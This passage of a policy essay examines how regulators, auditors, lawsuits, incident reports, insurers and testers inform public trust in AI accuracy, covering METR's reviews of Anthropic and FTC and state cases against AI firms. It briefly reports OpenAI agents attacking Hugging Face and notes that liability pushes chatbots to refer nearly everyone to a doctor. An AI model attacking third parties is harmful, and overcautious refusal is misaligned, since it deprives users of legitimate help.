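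METR has publicly disagreed with Anthropic, which makes its reviews much more informative than those of a reviewer that always agreed. METR's *Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section in the Anthropic Risk Report* found that the company's February report did not adequately support its conclusion. In November, METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed that the catastrophic risk from the company's July models was low, but METR thought the models might already have crossed Anthropic's own early warning threshold.

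These reviews concern catastrophes, so a patient can't learn from them how often Claude gets a drug dose wrong. They also describe an earlier point in time. The October review, for example, covered models that Anthropic had in mid-July.

### Reviewers who depend on the company

The usual objection to private auditors is that the companies they audit pay them, so an auditor who is too strict loses customers. A regulator could avoid this by collecting a fee from every company and choosing the auditor itself. But an auditor can also depend on a company in ways that don't involve money. In *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, Gyges (2026) argues that it is not, because METR has too few staff, Anthropic can revoke whatever authority METR has, and METR's people are too close to the company. METR itself discloses that it works in a shared research centre that hosts some employees of AI companies,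 and that some of its staff have strong social ties to such employees, which might require an accountant to withdraw from an audit.

Anthropic has since given METR more freedom. According to Akinai Kanehiro (2026), writing for a Japanese news site, Anthropic announced in October 2026 that six METR staff would have almost the same access to its internal systems as its own risk team, and that it would not be able to veto the publication of their risk analysis. This partly addresses the objection about publishing but not the one about authority, because Anthropic offered the access voluntarily and could withdraw it.

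Gyges's criticism is strongest against the idea that METR can restrain Anthropic. Amodei compared embedded evaluators to the supervisors regulators place inside banks, but those supervisors have legal powers. METR can still inform the public without such powers, as it did when it criticized the August report. But friendly reviewers may be too gentle, and outsiders would find that hard to detect. A second reviewer with the same access and no ties to the first would help, because people could compare their findings.

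### The European Commission's powers

The European Union now has legal powers that METR lacks. Since 2 August 2026, its AI Act has let the European Commission evaluate general-purpose models, restrict their access to the European market and fine their providers, as The Next Web reported that month. The Commission doesn't depend on the companies it regulates for permission or income.

But the public learns nothing from the Commission's power to evaluate models until the Commission uses it. The Commission needs staff who can recognise when a test is too easy, and it has to keep testing because companies release new models every few months. It will also face the conflict between access and publication that METR faced, because the most informative evidence may be a trade secret. If the Commission kept its evaluations confidential, people would learn about a model's faults only when the Commission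 restricted or fined the company. If it took no action, they couldn't tell whether the model had passed a test or had never been tested.

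## Penalties, incident reports and how findings reach the public

A regulator can fine a company it catches making a false claim, and the threat of fines can make other companies' claims more believable. In the earlier calculation, a company's praise for its own product was almost no evidence of quality until fines deterred most makers of bad products from praising theirs.

### When a penalty makes a claim informative

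Fines deter lies in the same way as the loss of reputation described earlier. A company that cares only about money will make a false claim if:

gain from the claim > chance of a penalty × size of the penalty

Suppose calling a chatbot safe earns its maker an extra $20 million, and regulators catch one false claim in ten. The fine then has to exceed $200 million to deter a lie.

The penalty also has to fall mainly on false claims. With a fine of $300 million, a company that lies expects to lose $30 million and keeps quiet. If courts punish 1% of companies whose claims are true, an honest company expects to lose $3 million and still speaks. But if courts punish 8% of them, an honest company expects to lose $24 million and keeps quiet too, so customers learn nothing from either company.

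A regulator can punish a claim only if it is specific enough to be proved false. A company that publishes an exact error rate therefore takes a legal risk that a rival avoids by calling its product "highly accurate".

### An error rate of 1 in 100,000

Pieces Technologies, a company in Dallas, sells hospitals an AI product that summarises patients' records. It advertised that the product drafts clinical notes for doctors and nurses "so they don't have to" (Singer, Hutnik and colleagues, 2024, *The Eyes of Texas are on AI*). It also claimed a "severe hallucination rate" of less than 1 in 100,000.

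The state's attorney general, Ken Paxton, investigated and announced a settlement in September 2024. The Texas Attorney General's press release says the investigation found "deceptive claims", but also says, more cautiously, that the figures were "likely inaccurate" and "may have deceived" hospitals. Pieces denied wrongdoing and said the press release misrepresented the agreement, according to Fierce Healthcare's *Texas attorney general, Pieces Technologies settle allegations of inaccurate generative AI advertising*. The settlement therefore doesn't establish whether Pieces broke the law or how often its product makes serious mistakes.

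Pieces paid no fine. If it advertises accuracy figures, it has to explain what they mean and how it calculated them, according to Law360's *Takeaways From Texas AG's Novel AI Health Settlement* (2024). To support a claim like this one, that fewer than 1 in 100,000 summaries contain a severe error, with 95% confidence, someone would have to check about 300,000 summaries and find no severe errors. A hospital that knew the method could see whether anyone had checked that many.

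Pieces also agreed to ensure that hospital staff understand how far they should rely on its products. This comes close to a legal duty to calibrate users' trust. But unless someone measured what staff believed afterwards, a company could claim to have met that duty just by showing them a training slide. Texas can still demand proof that Pieces is complying.

### Federal cases about AI claims

The Federal Trade Commission (FTC) polices deceptive advertising in the US. Several of its recent cases concern false claims about AI products.

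| Seller | What it told customers | What the FTC alleged | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| Workado | Its tool detects AI-written text with 98% accuracy | The tool was 53% accurate on general text | Final order, no fine |
| Three firms selling "Active Listening" | The service targets ads using conversations picked up by smart devices | It used no voice data and resold email lists | Proposed payments totalling $930,000 |
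| FBA Machine | Customers will earn a substantial income from online shops that use AI software | Customers lost more than $15 million | Proposed $15.7 million judgment, partly suspended |
| Air AI | Buyers are likely to earn a substantial income and can get refunds | The claims were false or unsupported | Proposed $18 million judgment |

All four cases led to settlements or proposed settlements, so the claims in them are allegations rather than court findings. The FTC can issue an administrative complaint, as it did against Workado, when it has "reason to believe" that someone is breaking the law.

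The Workado case is the most relevant to calibration. On the FTC's figures, a customer who believed the advertisement overtrusted the tool by 45 percentage points on ordinary text. The law firm Benesch notes that Workado received no financial penalty. Workado may have to pay up to $53,088 for each later violation of the order, but a company expecting the same treatment would risk little by making its first false claim. The FBA Machine judgment is about as large as the customers' losses. Even if the company paid all of it, a penalty of that size would deter fraud only if sellers expected to be caught nearly every time.

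The FTC's Workado order requires the company to email eligible customers about the order. This is useful for calibration because the correction goes to people who may have relied on the original claim.

*A Look at the FTC's Current Approach to AI Regulation* (DiResta, 2026) reports that the FTC now brings fewer cases about what AI products can do but still pursues false claims about them. In December 2025, the agency cancelled an earlier order against Rytr, whose AI writing tool could produce fake customer reviews. The FTC's *Order Reopening and Setting Aside Order* cites the Trump administration's AI Action Plan, which directed the agency to review past orders. Rytr's case was about how customers might misuse a tool, so cancelling the order didn't make it legally safer for companies to lie about their products' accuracy. But companies could see that a later administration may cancel a penalty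 imposed under an earlier one.

In July 2026, the FTC proposed its *Policy Statement Concerning the Suppression of Accuracy in Artificial Intelligence Systems* (2026), which could matter more than any of these cases. The public had until 31 July to comment. DiResta explains that under the proposal, a wrong answer from an AI would not in itself be deceptive, but misrepresenting how likely wrong answers are could be. The policy would give companies a reason to state error rates honestly, but would not require them to state error rates at all.

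### The states' suits against OpenAI

On 14 October 2026, the attorneys general of Arizona, Arkansas, Idaho, Iowa, Kansas, Montana, Nebraska and West Virginia sued OpenAI. Their main allegation, according to *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI* (Bernard and Hendrix, 2026), is that the company made unfounded safety claims, especially to parents, when its products were harmful. They also allege that it falsely presented ChatGPT as "trustworthy and reliable", and that ChatGPT gave dangerous medical advice, encouraged delusions, and assisted or failed to discourage violence and suicide.

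The states accuse OpenAI of keeping up a façade of safety, partly through an unfulfilled pledge to spend more of its computing power on safety research. A court could test that allegation by comparing what OpenAI promised with what it did, which would be easier than testing the claim that ChatGPT is unsafe.

OpenAI answered that it had built "industry-leading age-specific protections" and would add more, though "no system can be perfect" (*Eight States Sue OpenAI, Alleging ChatGPT Harms Teens*, 2026). It also said that nearly nine in ten teenage users use ChatGPT for learning, information, skills or productivity, and that teenagers spend under 15 minutes a day on it on average (Levy, 2026, *Eight states sue OpenAI saying ChatGPT hurt kids and lied to adults*). Those figures describe typical users, and the people allegedly harmed may have been far from typical. The states' examples don't show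 how common such harm is.

The eight suits are also weaker evidence than eight separate investigations would be, because the states coordinated, used the same lawyers and filed complaints with long identical passages.

The eight states want financial penalties and court-ordered safeguards, according to Scripps News' *OpenAI faces lawsuits from 8 states over ChatGPT's impact on children* (2026). Florida had already sued in June, and its attorney general alleges, among other things, that OpenAI "actively downplayed" ChatGPT's dangerous errors. A federal judge returned that case to state court in September, according to Dickerson's *Judge sends Fla. OpenAI, Altman suit back to state court* (2026). Two more states, Texas and California, have made similar accusations, according to Law360's *Texas Sues OpenAI, Altman Over ChatGPT Safety Claims* and Scripps News' *California AG calls OpenAI a ‘public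 nuisance’ in new lawsuit* (2026).

No court has yet decided whether OpenAI deceived anyone. A trial could bring out internal test results that the public would otherwise never see. But OpenAI might settle first, as Meta did in August when it agreed to pay $18 billion over claims that its social media harmed children. The public might then never learn whether the allegations against OpenAI were true.

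### What incident reports can show

Lawsuits are a haphazard way to learn about medical harm. CBS News' *ChatGPT's medical advice nearly killed a Florida man, lawsuit against OpenAI claims* describes a case that became public because the man sued. Someone with less serious injuries, or without a lawyer, might never have told anyone.

Regulators of drugs and medical devices require companies to report harm whether or not anyone sues. In the US, a device manufacturer generally has 30 days to tell the FDA after learning that its product may have contributed to a death or serious injury, or malfunctioned in a way that could cause one. Hospitals must report deaths linked to devices within ten working days. Drug companies have 15 days to report a serious side effect that isn't on the label. Doctors and patients can report voluntarily.

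These rules cover Apple's hypertension feature and the sepsis alarm that the FDA cleared, but not a general-purpose chatbot that isn't legally a medical device. The European Union's AI Act requires the makers of the most powerful general-purpose models to report serious incidents, including deaths and serious harm to health. California's SB 53 requires large developers to report certain "critical safety incidents", but it mainly covers catastrophes and loss of control over a model, so one patient's wrong dose wouldn't normally count. The public AI Incident Database relies heavily on news stories, so it misses harms that no journalist has covered.

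Even a strict reporting law would miss many cases. If a chatbot tells someone to stay at home and they die, their family may never see the conversation. If a hospital alarm fails to go off, the doctor may conclude that the disease was hard to spot.

Counts of reports can also mislead people about which product is more dangerous. Here are invented figures for two tools:

| | Tool A | Tool B |
|---|---|---|
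| Reports of harm | 40 | 10 |
| Times used | 2,000,000 | 100,000 |
| Reports per million uses | 20 | 100 |
| Share of harmful errors that anyone reports | 2% | 20% |
| Harmful errors per million uses | 1,000 | 500 |

If Tool A has four times as many incident reports as Tool B but people use it 20 times as often, its rate of reports is a fifth of Tool B's. Tool A could still cause harm twice as often per use if its users report a much smaller share of its errors. In practice, nobody knows what share goes unreported, and it can change suddenly if a news story prompts people to come forward. The FDA warns that its medical device reports can't be used on their own to work out how often a problem occurs. They also don't prove that the device caused the harm.

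Reports are still valuable because they can reveal failures that nobody thought to test for. Researchers need a random sample to find out how common those failures are. A chatbot company could remove the names from 2,000 randomly chosen health conversations and let outside doctors grade them. If 20 contained dangerous advice, the true rate would probably be between 0.6% and 1.5%. A failure that happened once in a million conversations would almost certainly not appear in the sample, so reports would remain the best way to find it.

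### What liability and insurance reveal

If companies have to compensate people they harm, their insurers need to estimate how often that will happen. Suppose one in every 100,000 users of a diagnostic app wins $500,000 from its maker each year. An insurer has to charge at least $5 per user a year to cover those payments, and $50 for an app that harms people ten times as often. Insurers lose money if they underestimate the danger and lose customers to competitors if they overestimate it, so the price of insurance can be a better guide to an app's safety than the maker's advertisements.

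However, premiums reflect only harm that leads to a successful claim. A missed cancer that nobody traces to the app costs the insurer nothing. Premiums also depend on how much courts award, and companies rarely publish what they pay. Insurers also have few past claims for new products. In January 2026, Verisk, which drafts standard policy wording for many US insurers, introduced optional exclusions for generative AI. An insurer may use one because it can't estimate the risk, so an exclusion doesn't show that the risk is high.

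Liability also gives companies an incentive to be overly cautious, because patients may sue a chatbot's maker if they are hurt by following bad advice but can't if they are hurt by ignoring good advice. The safest policy for the company is to send nearly everyone to a doctor, and most answers in the study by Reis, Agha-Mir-Salim and colleagues already did so unconditionally.

### When penalties discourage candour

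If a company tests its chatbot and finds that 2% of its answers are dangerous, anyone who sues the company can use that result as evidence. Without the test, the company could say it didn't know. OpenAI's rivals may learn this from the suits against it. Bernard and Hendrix report that the states cite OpenAI's own admissions about its agents' attack on Hugging Face, and the Florida Attorney General alleges that the company ignored warnings from its own experts. Using such evidence is fair, since a company shouldn't escape responsibility by confessing, but a company whose agents did the same thing next year might decide to keep quiet.

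Companies can also protect themselves by warning about everything. The Pieces settlement requires the company to disclose any "harmful or potentially harmful" uses of its products, according to Law360. Taken literally, that could produce a list so long that nurses wouldn't read it. The FTC's proposed policy has a better standard for a related problem, AI designed to pursue aims that users don't expect. Under that policy, disclosure has to be clear and prominent enough to change what customers expect, and a 40-page list of warnings would probably not meet that standard.

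Aviation offers a partial solution to the problem of unreported faults. US pilots who promptly report an unintentional mistake to NASA's Aviation Safety Reporting System can usually avoid a penalty, unless the mistake involved an accident or a crime. Regulators could similarly lower fines for AI faults that companies report and raise them for faults that companies hide. If a fault cost a company $10 million when it reported the fault and $100 million when someone else found it, reporting would be cheaper on average if the chance of discovery was above 10%. Victims should still get full compensation, since they were hurt just as badly either way. Regulators would also have to require companies to test for faults, since companies could otherwise avoid finding them.

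### Who can make a finding believable

A correct finding does little good if people don't believe the regulator who announces it, and most Americans have little confidence in their government's ability to regulate AI. Some caution is sensible. For example, Paxton's press release left out Pieces's denial, which Fierce Healthcare reported. Seven of the eight states that sued OpenAI in October have Republican attorneys general, which could make Democrats suspicious of the suits, but Arizona's attorney general, who isn't a Republican, made largely the same allegations.

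A good messenger would bring people's expectations of an AI closer to its measured performance, whether that meant trusting it more or less. Few researchers have tested which messengers do this for AI, so most of the evidence is indirect.

Doctors have the best claim to public trust. In Pew's 2025 survey, people who got health information from doctors were far more likely to call it highly accurate than people who got it from chatbots. Doctors' views can also change behaviour. In *Communicating doctors' consensus persistently increases COVID-19 vaccinations* (2022), Bartoš, Bauer and colleagues told Czech adults that about 90% of doctors trusted the vaccines, which raised vaccination by about 4 percentage points. But the earlier experiment with an AI clinic suggests that patients may follow a doctor who knows nothing about a tool's accuracy. Doctors therefore need reliable figures on accuracy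 before they can inform patients well.

Consumer testers could supply some of those figures. Consumer Reports buys the products it tests and carries no advertising from their makers, so it has little reason to favor them. Such a tester could put the same medical questions to several chatbots, which most doctors don't have time to do. There is little direct evidence of how much its verdicts would affect trust in AI. A company could also change its model the week after the results came out, and they might no longer apply.

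Journalists can report what both sides leave out, as Fierce Healthcare did, but they can also repeat a company's or university's exaggeration, as 24x7 did with the Johns Hopkins alarm. They are therefore more useful for checking other people's claims than for measuring accuracy.

Labels have the advantage of appearing where people choose what to use. In 1998, Los Angeles County began requiring restaurants to display hygiene grades. Jin and Leslie (2003), in *The Effect of Information on Product Quality*, found that customers responded to the grades, restaurants became cleaner and fewer people went to hospital with food poisoning. Ho, Ashwood and Handan-Nader (2019) re-examined the data in *New Evidence on Information Disclosure through Restaurant Hygiene Grading* and found no good evidence of the health benefit. A single grade would also be less useful for a chatbot than for a restaurant,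 because the same chatbot may be good at explaining a blood test but bad at recognising an emergency.

The chatbot can show a different figure for each kind of question, while someone is deciding whether to believe the answer. Cues about accuracy improved physicians' diagnoses in a trial described earlier. But the company controls the display, and the confidence that chatbots express is often wrong. Quoting an outside test would be better, for example: "People using this chatbot chose the right level of care 45 times in 100, according to testers at this university." If the FTC adopted its proposed policy, a company that inflated the number could face a deception case.

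The most promising arrangement is probably for independent testers to produce the figures and for doctors and chatbots to repeat them. Researchers could test this by giving randomly chosen groups the same figure from different messengers and comparing how close each group's own estimates end up to it.

### A public measure of calibration

To show whether such efforts were working, a survey would have to ask about particular tasks, with questions such as "If 100 people like you asked a chatbot how urgently they needed care, how many would end up with the right answer?" Outside testers would then give real people medical cases with known answers, have them use current chatbots, and count how many got it right. Repeating the survey and the test every six months would show whether trust rose and fell with reliability.

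The table gives invented results for two rounds. Each cell shows the percentage of answers the public expected to be right, then the percentage that were right in the test.

| Task | First round | Second round |
|---|---|---|
| Understanding a blood test | 70 expected, 90 tested | 72 expected, 92 tested |
| Judging how urgent symptoms are | 70 expected, 50 tested | 72 expected, 60 tested |
| Checking a drug dose | 68 expected, 80 tested | 70 expected, 65 tested |
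| Average | 69 expected, 73 tested | 71 expected, 72 tested |

The average gap shrank from 4 points to 1, even though people hadn't noticed where AI had changed. The public's expectations rose by 2 points on every task, while the chatbots improved by 2 points on blood tests and 10 on urgency but got 15 points worse on drug doses. People also expected almost the same accuracy on all three tasks, so their resolution was poor.

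The organisers should publish the spread of answers as well as the average, since an average of 70 could come from half the public expecting 100 and the other half expecting 40. They should report results separately for frequent chatbot users, whose mistakes matter most when a tool gets worse. A small bonus for accurate estimates would discourage people from using the question to express a general opinion of AI. The organisers would need funding that doesn't depend on the results, and a commitment to publish even if the results showed that the public should trust a popular chatbot less.

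The survey would cost far less than the companies spend on advertising, but it would measure only trust in AI's answers, not trust in the companies.
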